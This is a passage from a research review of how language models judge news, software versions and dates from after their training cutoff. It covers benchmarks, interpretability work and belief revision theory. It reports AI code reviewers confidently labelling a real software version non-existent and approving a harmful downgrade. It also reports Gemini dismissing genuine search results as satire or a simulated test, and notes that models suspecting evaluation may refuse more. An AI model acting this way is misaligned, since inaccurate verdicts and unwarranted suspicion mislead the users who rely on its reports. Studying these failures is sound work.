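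Shah and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the record was defensible, since nothing in the prompt suggested that it had gaps. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the newest models as agents that could take actions, and the same defence applies to them. In one task, a user asks to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". Two reservations match, but the search tool returns only the first. Across 16 tasks like this one, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra went ahead with the requested action in 93 to 100% of runs.

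When the search result included a note that other records might also match, the newest models went ahead in only 3 to 14% of runs. When only the tool's description mentioned this limit, they did so in 38 to 81%. The note made almost no difference to 35 earlier models, which went ahead in 79% of runs even with it. The newest models are therefore much better than earlier ones at responding to a clear sign of incompleteness, especially one next to the result. Zhao and colleagues caution that the version without any sign tests the interface more than the agent. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a stronger model cannot supply a fact about completeness that the interface leaves out.

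### From a record in the prompt to a training cutoff

A question about a recent event usually comes without a reminder of where the model's knowledge ends, so it is closer to the highlights digest than to a *ClosureBench* prompt. If models treat their own memory the way they treat an unlabelled list, we should expect over-closure, and ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture fits that pattern. An agent makes a similar mistake when it treats a failed web search as proof that an event did not happen.

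The comparison is less discouraging for events well after the cutoff. For these events, a model's memory resembles the main-track index, which may be good for what it covers but does not cover the question. Models handled such records better than partial ones. CROWN-QA includes records that cover the wrong period, but Min and colleagues report no separate figure for them. Min and colleagues also removed items that a model could solve by noticing that two years were different. A question about January 2026 is one of these easy cases for a model whose knowledge ends in September 2024, provided the model has both dates available.

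Training data from the last months before a cutoff is more like the digest, because it covers the right period but has unmarked gaps. This suggests that a model that knows today's date might be more likely to wrongly conclude that an event missing from its training data didn't happen if the event was just before its cutoff than if it was a year after. Neither benchmark tests this, because neither asks models about real events or anything they learned in training.

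The measured rates also do not apply to chatbots answering questions about the news. CROWN-QA's three models are small, and its prompts tell them to use only the evidence provided, whereas a chatbot can also consider how plausible a claim is. A model can see that a title is missing from a list of three, but it cannot be as sure that an event is missing from its own memory.

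## How models judge claims about events after their cutoff

A language model can't search its weights for a missing fact, but its internal activity differs between familiar and unfamiliar names. This difference helps explain why models abstain or invent details, but not why they deny that recent events happened. The best evidence on denial comes from tests in which researchers gave models true and false claims about recent events and counted the verdicts. The answer to an unfamiliar claim was "true", "false" or "unsure", depending on the model and on which answers the researchers allowed.

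### A signal for familiar names

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the source of abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used circuit tracing, a method that splits a model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to something recognizable, and estimates which features strengthen or suppress which others. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. Asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't know, it said that it couldn't tell. The traces suggest that this happens as follows:

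1. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks the assistant a question.
2. A name that the model knows activates other features, which suppress the "can't answer" group.
3. With the default suppressed, the model goes on to give an answer.
4. An unfamiliar name leaves the default in place, so the model declines.

The researchers checked this by artificially activating the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. The model then claimed that Batkin plays chess.

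The same mechanism can fail without any intervention, because a model can recognize a name without having the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Apparently, his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, but the model lacked information about his publications. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it declined.

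In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They sorted athletes, films, cities and songs by whether a model could recall facts about them, and found directions in its internal activity that separated known from unknown names across all four types. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the chat version of the model decline questions about things it knew, while strengthening the "known" direction made it invent details about things it didn't know. The researchers had located these directions in the base model, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to declining to answer.

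These experiments explain why a model abstains when its default of declining to answer stays on, and why it invents an answer when something wrongly suppresses that default. They don't explain denial, because an unfamiliar name is only a reason to answer "I can't say", and neither study traced how a model goes from not recognizing a name to claiming "that doesn't exist" or "that didn't happen".

The signal also responds to names, and an event after the cutoff often combines familiar names in a new way. Every name in "US forces captured Nicolás Maduro" was familiar long before 2026. If ChatGPT works like Claude 3.5 Haiku, these names would suppress the default, and the model would answer from training data in which Maduro is still president. It would then give an outdated answer about who governs Venezuela, and it might deny that Maduro had been captured if a user said so. If this guess about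 the mechanism is right, models should deny surprising news about famous people more often than equally surprising news about people absent from their training data, which researchers could test.

### True news and its negation

The most direct measurements of denial come from small models. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues tested two of Meta's Llama models and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. They collected 2,801 descriptions of real news from after the models' training cutoffs and 2,700 from American publications between 2016 and 2020, before the cutoffs. They then used a separate program to make a negated version of each description. The prompt asked whether each event had occurred and allowed only "True" or "False" as an answer.

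| Model | True news called false, before cutoff | True news called false, after cutoff | Negated news called true, before cutoff | Negated news called true, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26% | 25% | 54% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 65% | 42% | 28% |
| Phi-3-mini | 86% | 91% | 3% | 2% |

Models labeled between 25% and 91% of true post-cutoff news as false, but the cutoff accounts for little of this. Phi-3-mini already mislabeled 86% of true news from years that its training data covered. Llama-3-8B mislabeled about a quarter of true news in both periods, and its more common error was labeling negated news as true. Only Llama-3.2-3B changed much between periods, and its 13-point rise is hard to attribute to the date because the recent news was all political, while the older news was a random sample of general news.

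The paper reports that models hallucinated on 57% of post-cutoff questions, but this overall figure combines these opposite tendencies. With Llama-3-8B, the greater risk is that it accepts false claims, while with Phi-3-mini the risk is almost entirely that it rejects true ones.

Alessa and colleagues also report how often each model judged both members of a pair correctly. Together with the separate accuracies, this is enough to work out every combination of answers for the post-cutoff news:

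| Model | Accepts the event, rejects its negation (correct) | "True" to both | "False" to both | Rejects the event, accepts its negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 21% | 54% | 21% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15% | 20% | 57% | 8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 8% | 1% | 90% | 1% |

A model that infers an event did not happen because it has no record of it should reject the event and accept its negation. The models did this for only 1 to 8% of pairs. Phi-3-mini answered "False" to both versions of 90% of the stories, which looks more like a general tendency to reject statements than a conclusion about what happened.

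Closed-world reasoning could still explain some of these answers, because a news description usually contains more than one claim. "The minister did not resign over the leak" still implies that there was a leak. A model that had concluded there was no leak could reject both this sentence and the original without contradicting itself. The accuracies alone don't show how often that happened, but they do show that a count of true stories called false would, on its own, overstate how often these models reasoned from a missing record.

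### ChatGPT's verdicts on headlines

An earlier experiment allowed replies that expressed uncertainty. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 40 real headlines about US politics, half of them true. The prompt imitated an ordinary user by starting with "I saw something today that claimed", followed by the headline and a question about whether it was likely to be true. Three of the researchers classified the replies.

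| Headlines | Judged true | Unsure | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 (15%) | 13 (65%) | 4 (20%) |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 (10%) | 18 (90%) |

ChatGPT usually abstained when given a true headline, often writing "It is possible that" and then stating that it had no information. It did much better on false headlines, but it may not have identified them as false from their content alone. The false headlines were older than the true ones, so they were more likely to be in its training data. New stories often concern events that are absent from a model's training data, a difficulty that DeVerna and colleagues call the "breaking news problem."

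The 90% figure is also a misleading guide to how often ChatGPT's "false" verdicts are right. In this set, 18 of the 22 headlines it called false were false, or 82%. But half the headlines in the set were false, and most people see a much higher share of true news. If 90 of every 100 headlines were true, ChatGPT would, at the same error rates, call 18 of the true ones false, along with 9 of the 10 false ones. Two thirds of its "false" verdicts would then be wrong. The sample is too small for a firm estimate, but at any similar error rates, a higher share of true headlines would make "false" verdicts much less reliable.

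To measure how the verdicts affected readers, the researchers then recruited 2,159 people in the United States and asked some of them whether they believed each headline, with or without ChatGPT's reply underneath. When ChatGPT had called a true headline false, seeing the reply reduced belief in that headline by 12.75 percentage points. This is direct evidence that denials do harm, although it comes from only four headlines.

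When ChatGPT expressed uncertainty about a false headline, readers' belief in the headline rose by about 9 points, perhaps because they took "it is possible" as mild support, though only two headlines fell into this group. Fact checks written by people improved a separate group's ability to tell true headlines from false ones by 18 points, while ChatGPT's replies produced no significant improvement. Replying "this is possible, but I have no information" instead of denying recent events still helps readers much less than a fact check, and the exact wording of the uncertainty may matter.

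### News claims three days early

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent models the same option. The benchmark, built from the news of November 2025, contains 4,392 claims about 737 events, divided about equally into real, fake and ambiguous. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the claims, and human reviewers checked them. Models saw each claim with a short note on the people or organizations involved and a list of headlines, then labeled the claim "real", "fake" or "ambiguous".

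The most relevant condition used only headlines from at least three days before the event, so a model with an earlier cutoff usually had nothing that could confirm or refute the detailed claim it was given. Reviewers judged "ambiguous" to be the right answer for 3,698 claims, or 84%.

| Model | Matches the reviewers, three days early |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7% |
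| GPT-5.1 | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.7% |

Llama-3.3-70B answered "ambiguous" for at most 28% of the claims where that was the correct answer, even though the prompt offered it as an option. Its score was almost the same, at 22.6%, in a repeat of the test with news from December 2025. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did far better, so size does not explain the failure.

A program that answered "ambiguous" every time would have scored 84%, higher than any model in the table. A second measure corrects for this by giving equal weight to the three possible answers. GPT-5.2 scored 64% on it, while the program would have scored about 30%, so GPT-5.2 was doing more than avoiding a verdict. Some events are predictable. For example, headlines from three days earlier can be enough to settle a claim about a scheduled meeting.

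None of these scores separates true claims called fake from false claims called real, so they measure unjustified verdicts in both directions. Xu and colleagues do break down GPT-5.2's mistakes on 1,390 fake claims. The model was given headlines up to the day of the event that were enough to refute each claim. It accepted three claims as real, called 147 ambiguous and returned nothing for 83, so the main error for a strong model with good evidence was under-closure.

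### Questions about recent events

In another recent test, models had to supply facts instead of judging claims. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, introduced EHQ-3000, a set of 3,000 questions in four groups of 750, and ran it on 14 models in August 2026 without search or extended reasoning. One group covers events after the models' cutoffs, in politics, science, sports, economics and world affairs. The others cover invented people and places, obscure but real facts, and values blacked out of a document in the prompt.

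A program sorted the replies into abstentions, hedged answers, flat correct answers and flat wrong answers. The overall score combines three quantities:

$$\text{EHQ} = 0.30\,R + 0.45\,F + 0.25\,C$$

Here $R$ is the share of replies that abstain or hedge, $F$ is the share that are not flat wrong answers, and $C$ measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when it gives a flat answer. The researchers weighted these terms this way because they judged flat wrong answers to be the most harmful.

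| Model | Abstains or hedges | Avoids flat wrong answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 84% | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 89% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 68% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 50% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 37% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 35% | 0.31 |

These scores combine all four groups of questions, and the document questions make the models look more cautious than they were on the other three. In a check of 259 document questions, models correctly declined to supply the missing value about 97% of the time. If they did equally well on the remaining document questions, they held back on only about 38% of questions in the other three groups, averaged over the 14 models. The true figure is probably higher, because the sorting program missed some cautious replies. In a hand-checked sample, it understated the share of abstentions and hedges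 by about 14 percentage points.

Models answered 4.8% of the questions about recent events correctly and without hedging. These answers were presumably lucky or well-informed guesses, such as naming the favorite in a contest. A model can therefore give a useful answer about an event it has no record of, as long as it presents the answer as a guess.

Models that scored well on recent events also scored well on invented people and places (a correlation of 0.95). That would make sense if both depend on a signal like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, since a fictional institute and one founded last month are equally absent from a model's weights. A model without search may be unable to tell them apart, so it may wrongly deny that the new institute exists, just as it would correctly deny that the fictional one does.

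This kind of test detects invented answers more readily than denials that an event happened. A question such as "Who won?" prompts the model for a name, and a model that gives the wrong one has accepted that the contest took place. None of the four labels covers denial, so a reply that no such contest took place could count as a flat wrong answer or as an abstention, depending on its wording. EHQ-3000 also has no matching questions about events before the cutoff, so a high score might partly reflect a tendency to decline too often. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

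In all four comparisons within a model family, the newer model did better, by an average of 0.05 points. Four comparisons are too few for a statistically significant result, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still ranked twelfth of 14.

### How believable is an unfamiliar claim?

Unlike a true-or-false verdict, a rating scale can show how far from "false" a model judges an unfamiliar claim to be. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, whose training data end in October 2023, to rate the believability of claims about eight later events from 1 to 7. The events included the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in March 2024 and the Paris Olympics. There were 40 true claims and 240 false ones, which GPT-4o had written.

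The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini what basis it had for judging each false claim. It reported no factual basis for 108 claims. For another 122, it reported general knowledge sufficient to reject the claim, such as that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips in people.

| Claims | Average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|
| True | 4.03 |
| False, no reported basis | 3.75 |
| False, rejected from general knowledge | 2.76 |

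When the model had no basis for judging the claims, it rated false ones just below 4, the middle of the scale, and only slightly lower than true ones. When it could express degrees of belief, it neither dismissed unfamiliar claims nor accepted them. It was justified in giving lower ratings to claims that contradicted general knowledge.

Two features of the design weaken this result. GPT-4o-mini rated each claim in the role of an American adult, so the ratings partly reflect the model's prediction of how such a person would react. Some of the true claims also describe facts from before October 2023, such as the claim that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, started Project 2025 in 2022. Claims like this could raise the average for true claims, but they can't explain why false claims without any known basis also received ratings near the middle.

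### What might turn doubt into denial

If models often give unfamiliar claims a middling rating or answer "unsure", unfamiliarity alone cannot explain why a model says that an event did not happen. Five other explanations are common or plausible, but some have stronger evidence than others.

| Possible trigger | Support for a link to denial |
|---|---|
| The event is surprising | Anecdotes, with indirect experimental support |
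| The event is politically charged | Anecdotes |
| The question takes the event for granted | Anecdotes |
| The prompt forces a choice between true and false | Experiments, though the direction of the error depends on the model |
| Training against false premises and misinformation | An argument, plus mixed results from prompts |

**Surprise.** The capture of a sitting president was very unlikely in advance, and a low prior is a good reason for doubt. Guo and colleagues provide indirect evidence that surprise matters, since GPT-4o-mini rated false claims roughly one point lower when they conflicted with its general knowledge. But those claims were false, so the model was right to rate them lower. A more useful test would compare true events that forecasters had expected with true events they had thought very unlikely, all from the same weeks after the cutoff. Surprise can't be necessary for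 denial, because Qwen3 32B denied that copper horse armor was a recognized item in Minecraft, and nothing about that item is surprising.

**Politics.** The most famous denials concern politics, but journalists are also more likely to test chatbots on political news and to publish the failures. The experiments don't correct for this because they offer no comparison with other subjects. All 40 headlines in the study by DeVerna and colleagues were political, as was all the post-cutoff news that Alessa and colleagues used. Political wording may also lead a model to return an empty reply, which is unhelpful but isn't a denial. Xu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's 83 empty replies in LiveFact to safety filters that react to words about conflicts and political leaders.

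**Presupposition.** "Why did the mayor resign?" presupposes a resignation, while "Did the mayor resign?" does not. A model that finds no record of the presupposed event may correct the user, as Perplexity did when it rejected the premise of the question about Maduro. But a presupposition does not always lead to denial. The question about copper horse armor also presupposed that the item existed, and some models abstained, some denied it and some invented an answer. Denial can also occur without a presupposition, since ChatGPT 3.5 called four true headlines false when the prompt left their truth open. A fair test would ask the same model both kinds of question about the same events.

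The Maduro question combined all three features, so repeating it would not show which mattered. Researchers would have to vary them separately, for instance by asking about an unexpected sports result and an expected election result, each with and without the presupposition.

**Forced choice.** When a prompt allows only "True" or "False", a model can't say that it lacks information, so some unsupported verdicts are unavoidable. Which way they go depends on the model and can also depend on the prompt's wording. Under identical instructions, Phi-3-mini called 91% of true post-cutoff news false, while Llama-3-8B called 25% of it false and accepted most of the negated news as well. When Alessa and colleagues tried a stricter prompt, which told models to answer "False" if they lacked reliable information, Llama-3-8B's rejection rate for true post-cutoff news rose from 25% to 64%. That instruction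 states the closed-world assumption, so a model that follows it will reject true claims about events it has no reliable information on.

In LiveFact, Xu and colleagues report lower scores in "Classification Mode", which they describe as forcing a verdict. According to their formulas, however, both modes appear to score the same answers against different keys, one with the eventual truth and one with what the headlines could support at the time. The gap between the modes would then reflect the change of key rather than the loss of the option to say "ambiguous". Offering that option is also not enough to prevent unjustified verdicts, since Llama-3.3-70B still gave them on most of the early claims.

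Training against false premises and misinformation could also make a model reject true claims, but the experiment closest to testing this changed only the prompt. Guo and colleagues gave two models a briefing on 13 groups of persuasion tactics common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. The table shows average ratings for the true claims and the false claims about which each model reported no factual basis.

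| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini (true / false) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (true / false) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 / 3.75 | 5.26 / 4.38 |
| Tactics | 4.20 / 2.90 | 4.82 / 4.38 |
| Tactics, plus a reminder that persuasive wording does not make a claim false | 4.69 / 3.03 | 5.40 / 3.44 |

As critics of such training would predict, the briefing on tactics lowered Gemini's ratings of true claims and left its ratings of false ones unchanged. Adding the reminder reversed the drop. GPT-4o-mini showed no such drop, and neither did 749 American adults in a similar experiment, whose average rating for true claims stayed at about 5.1 under every briefing. Gemini's result is also weak evidence about unfamiliar events, because its training data run to January 2025, after most of the events in the test. The data may well have included evidence for the true claims it rated lower.

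Researchers could test the effect of training itself by post-training two copies of one model, giving only one extra practice in correcting false premises, and then asking both about real events after the cutoff. They would also need to include false claims about the same period, because a copy that had only become more credulous would deny fewer real events and so appear better.

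## Unfamiliar software, documents and dates treated as errors, fakes or tests

The experiments on unfamiliar claims recorded only what models answered. A model with tools can also act on a wrong answer, for example by editing a file to remove something it takes for a mistake. Most of the evidence for this is individual cases from developer forums, code repositories and blogs. These cases show that such mistakes happen but not how often, because people rarely post about code reviews that went well.

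### Corrections to working code

In March 2026, three AI code reviewers agreed that version 6 of actions/checkout did not exist, almost four months after its release. This GitHub component copies a project's code onto the machine that runs its automated tasks. In *Fix claude-code-review checkout action version* (2026), justin808 proposed replacing version 6 with version 4, supposedly the latest. Claude called this a "straightforward, correct fix", Greptile's reviewer gave it a confidence score of 5 out of 5, and Bugbot, from the code editor Cursor, described version 6 as non-existent. The developer merged the change the next day. The component's changelog has listed version 6.0.0 since 20 November 2025, when Sciple added it in *update readme/changelog for v6* (2025).

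The reviewers saw a version number that was probably missing from their models' training data, and they either had no list of releases or did not consult one. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the description they were given said that version 6 did not exist, and they may have repeated that claim. An AI may also have made the original mistake, since the name of the branch (the separate copy of the code) that held the change included "codex", the name of OpenAI's coding agent. The only test listed was a formatting check, which would pass whether or not version 6 existed.

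The harm was small because version 4 still existed and the project's other workflows already used it. But the workflow lost two later improvements: a newer runtime and a separate file for stored credentials.

Claude does not always make this mistake. Two months earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had helped update the same component from version 6.0.1 to 6.0.2 in a project run by sjnims (2026). The project's files already used version 6, so the model had evidence that it existed.

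Model names cause the same problem. In *FALSE BUG*, a forum post from June 2025, a Cursor user reported that Bugbot had flagged the name `claude-sonnet-4-20250514` as invalid. According to the warning, "Claude 4" did not exist, so requests using the name would fail. The name was valid, and a developer who trusted the warning would have switched a working program back to an older model.

Automated reviewers can also object to the current year. Kozlowski (2026), a Linux kernel developer, quoted an automated review of code submitted in March 2026 that carried a 2026 copyright notice. According to the bot, the year was "in the future" and should be "2024 or current year". The notice already gave the current year, so it needed no change. Mistakes like this can take longer to deal with when they are presented as a diagnosis. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user described working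 on a fault in a company's account system while the model kept blaming a wrong date on the machine. Users who don't realize that the model has the year wrong may look for a clock problem that doesn't exist.

Models also write outdated code without correcting anyone. tianpan.co's *Your Model Thinks Your Stack Is Two Years Old* (2026) calls the resulting defects the "training-cutoff bug class" and gives the example of a configuration file written for an old version of Tailwind, a web design tool. This is a stale answer in the form of code, whereas the checkout change also removed a correct value from the file being edited. Moving to an older version can also bring back security holes. In *ChatGPT suggests library versions that are 12-24 months old*, a user named wa complained that the suggested versions often had known vulnerabilities.

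### Rival explanations for an unfamiliar date

Gemini 2.5's written reasoning, which a user posted in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, shows which explanations it considered. The user had told it that the day was 3 April 2025, and a script's output had dates from 2025 as well. Gemini took the year to be 2024 and listed four possibilities:

- The user made a typing error, which it rated most likely.
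- The user really believed it was 2025.
- The user was testing it.
- The clock on the user's computer was wrong.

The list omits the correct explanation, that the model's information was old. In its reply, Gemini gave the date as 3 April 2024 and cited its "internal system clock", which it does not have.

A small calculation shows how much that omission matters. Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to the year being 2025 before the user mentions a date. Suppose that if it is 2025, 99% of users who mention the year will write 2025. If it is still 2024, suppose that 1% will do so: 0.5% through a typing error, 0.3% because of a wrong clock and 0.2% as a test. After the user writes "2025", Bayes' theorem gives

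$$P(\text{it is 2025} \mid \text{message}) = \frac{0.99\,q}{0.99\,q + 0.01\,(1-q)}$$

| $q$ before the message | Probability that it is 2025 after the message |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 9% |
| 0 | 0% |

When $q$ is zero, the other explanations share all of the probability, however unlikely each was at first. A typing error gets 50%, a wrong clock 30% and a test 20%, so a typing error becomes the most likely explanation without any evidence for it. The model can avoid this without being especially trusting, since even a 10% chance that time has passed is enough for one ordinary message to settle the matter. Estimating today's date from the cutoff and the usual release lag would put $q$ much higher than 10%.

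Once a model has ruled out the correct explanation, more evidence may push it toward stranger ones. A typo can explain one date, and a wrong clock can explain every timestamp on one computer, but neither can explain a page of dated news articles. A hoax, a simulation or a test can explain any amount of evidence, so these explanations seem more plausible to the model as the evidence grows.

The reported cases fit this pattern, though they come from different users rather than an experiment. Gemini 2.5 called a date given on its own a probable typo. In *Time craziness from the past* (2025), it dismissed as "hypothetical" a screenshot of the date on a user's phone. According to *Gemini 2.5 Pro Feedback*, the model took a user for a time traveler after a conversation lasting several days. That explanation is consistent with everything the user knows about 2025 and keeps 2024 as the current year.

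### Real sources read as satire or fiction

Cases of a model judging a genuine document or institution to be fake are harder to find than software cases, and most published ones involve Gemini. The most detailed is *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a blog post whose writer asked Gemini 3 Pro a few questions in February 2026 and read its reasoning. One question was who leads the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense since September 2025. Gemini's search results included pages from the news outlet Ocean State Media and from SpaceForce.mil. Its reasoning treated these pages as suspicious because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president, which "screams alternate reality or satire to me".

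Even without knowledge of 2026, the model had poor grounds for its conclusion. Addresses ending in .mil belong to the US military, and a satirist could not easily get one. The "alternate reality" also included Trump's election to a second term, which happened in November 2024, two months before the January 2025 cutoff that Google states for the model. The model may have treated the election as fictional because its training data contained little from the last months before the cutoff.

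Gemini still gave the correct answer, Pete Hegseth, and a user who didn't open the reasoning would have seen nothing odd. The blogger found that the model "nearly always" reached a reasonable answer, but only after a lot of time and text spent on elaborate hypotheticals. When asked which language models were the most advanced, it described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, both of which existed, as part of a trend of "fictional projections". The harm is greater when the model gives the user its mistaken conclusion, as Gemini 3 did when it called Karpathy's articles AI-generated fakes.

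A commenter on the post suggested that the suspicion might be a side effect of training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. Such attacks often depend on convincing a model of odd things about its situation. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists protection against prompt injection among the model's safeguards, but the link between that protection and the model's disbelief is a guess.

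### Present-day dates read as signs of a test

Another question in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* was about Vance hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. Gemini concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing how it handled information about the future. The prompt correctly gave the date as 12 February 2026, which should have resolved the confusion, but Gemini treated the date as further evidence for its theory.

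That reasoning combines two beliefs, that the scenario is fake and that someone is evaluating the model. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses an AI judge to label these separately as "fiction" and "test". The two beliefs can lead to different mistakes. A model that thinks it is writing fiction may make things up. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini considered that the user might want a "future forecast" presented as current news. A user who asked for real news could easily mistake such a forecast for fact.

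*Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* (2026) describes a possible case of this error. While converting a user's website to another format, a Google coding agent offered to add references for statements about a current war. All the links it added led to missing pages. The agent's explanation involved a belief that 2026 was still in the future, though it might have invented links even without that belief.

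The effects of suspecting a test are less clear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated suspicions had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved in benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that such suspicions made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in a safety test. Neither finding is about dates, but if a present-day date also made a model refuse more, it might refuse harmless requests from real users.

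Models are often right to suspect a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told an automated auditor "I think you're testing me" when the auditor pressed it to agree with certain political views, as Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* recounts. It was being tested, and the evaluators called the test "somewhat clumsy", according to Fortune (2025). The model showed this kind of awareness about 13% of the time. It was suspicious because of the auditor's behavior, which would have been odd whatever the date.

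Google gives a similar example from its safety tests of Gemini 3 Pro. The model had just sent an email at 6:00 a.m. in the scenario, but the message was timestamped 8:00. Gemini flagged this as a possible "simulation artifact", which was reasonable because the times conflicted and the environment was simulated. The scenario was set on 22 November 2024, before the model's cutoff and about a year before Google published the report. Real users nearly always write after the cutoff, so a date that seems to be in the future is poor evidence of a test and may even point slightly toward real use.

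Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro expressed frustration during training when situations seemed contradictory or impossible, sometimes along with the thought that its environment was unrealistic. In one case it wrote "My trust in reality is fading". A 2026 news page could seem just as impossible to a model that treats 2024 as the current year, but Google attributes none of its examples to dates after the cutoff.

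### Looking things up before changing them

Suspicion of unfamiliar software is often justified as well. Codacy's *AI Coding Assistant Dependency Version Selection Risks* cites research by the security company Sonatype on nearly 37,000 upgrade recommendations from AI models. About 28% were hallucinated, and more than 10,000 pointed to versions missing from every package registry, the public catalogues from which developers download packages.

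Suppose a reviewer checks 100 such recommendations, of which 28 name invented versions and 20 name real versions released after the reviewer's own cutoff. It will recognize none of these 48 versions. Since 58% of them are invented, it has good reason to raise a doubt, but if it "corrects" all 48, it will break 20 valid choices. The proportions would be very different if the versions came from a program that reads them from the registry, so the source of a version number matters too.

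A lookup can separate the two groups. A public registry is close to a complete record of the packages it hosts, much like an airline's table of its own flights, so a version missing from it almost certainly does not exist there. The exceptions are mostly private packages, which have their own registries. Other suspicions also have consequences that a model or its user can check:

| Suspicion | Where to check | What would support it |
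|---|---|---|
| The version does not exist | The package's registry or release page | The version is missing |
| The model name is invalid | The provider's current list, or a trial request | The provider rejects the name |
| The date is a typing error | Other dates in the same files | They give a different year |
| The clock is wrong | An outside time service | It disagrees with the clock |
| The document is forged | The issuing body's own site | The site disowns it, or lacks it long after publication |
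| The situation is a test | Details within the scenario | They contradict each other |

None of these checks treats novelty as evidence against an item, since a genuine item released after the cutoff would be just as new to the model. A reviewer that cannot run a check can leave the version number unchanged and ask the developer to confirm it. Confirming a real version takes the developer a minute, and asking still catches an invented one.

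A software version can exist and still be unsafe. In Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded*, a model recommended color 5.0.1 and color-string 2.1.1, two real releases that attackers had compromised after the model's cutoff. Models need current security warnings to identify such releases.

The date is harder to check because the software around a model can supply the wrong one. In *Today is the Wrong Year* (2026), a Cursor user whose computer had the right date suspected that the editor was passing 2025 to the model. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, attributed the error to the model and reported "mixed results" from changing the system prompt. A lookup also helps only if the model treats the results as real, and Gemini 3 Pro dismissed its search results as simulated.

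## Belief revision: correcting a mistake and recording a change

When a web page contradicts something a model learned in training, the model cannot consistently accept both. Belief revision theory describes how an ideal reasoner should decide what to give up. It also distinguishes beliefs that were always wrong from beliefs that were right until the world changed, two cases that are easy to confuse after a cutoff.

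### Adding and removing beliefs

The standard theory, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, which raise a similar problem because repealing a rule has no effect if the remaining rules still imply it.

AGM represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences, $K$, that includes everything that follows logically from it. No real reasoner believes every consequence of its beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore took $K$ to be what someone is committed to believing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains. There are three operations on this set:

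- Expansion, $K + p$, adds the sentence $p$ and its consequences and removes nothing.
- Contraction, $K \div p$, removes $p$, along with enough other sentences that $p$ no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever would contradict it.

Revision combines the other two. The reasoner first removes "not $p$" and then adds $p$:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

AGM sets six basic requirements, called postulates, that any acceptable method of revision must meet, and more than one method can meet them. In the table, $\mathrm{Cn}$ means "all the logical consequences of".

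| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K*p = \mathrm{Cn}(K*p)$ | The new set includes all its own consequences |
| Success | $p \in K*p$ | The reasoner always accepts the new sentence |
| Inclusion | $K*p \subseteq K+p$ | Revision adds nothing that expansion would not add |
| Vacuity | If $\neg p \notin K$, then $K*p = K+p$ | If the new sentence contradicts nothing, add it and drop nothing |
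| Consistency | $K*p$ is consistent if $p$ is | The new set is contradictory only if the new sentence is |
| Extensionality | If $p$ and $q$ are logically equivalent, $K*p = K*q$ | The wording makes no difference |

Language models are unlikely to meet the last requirement, since their answers often change with the wording of a question.

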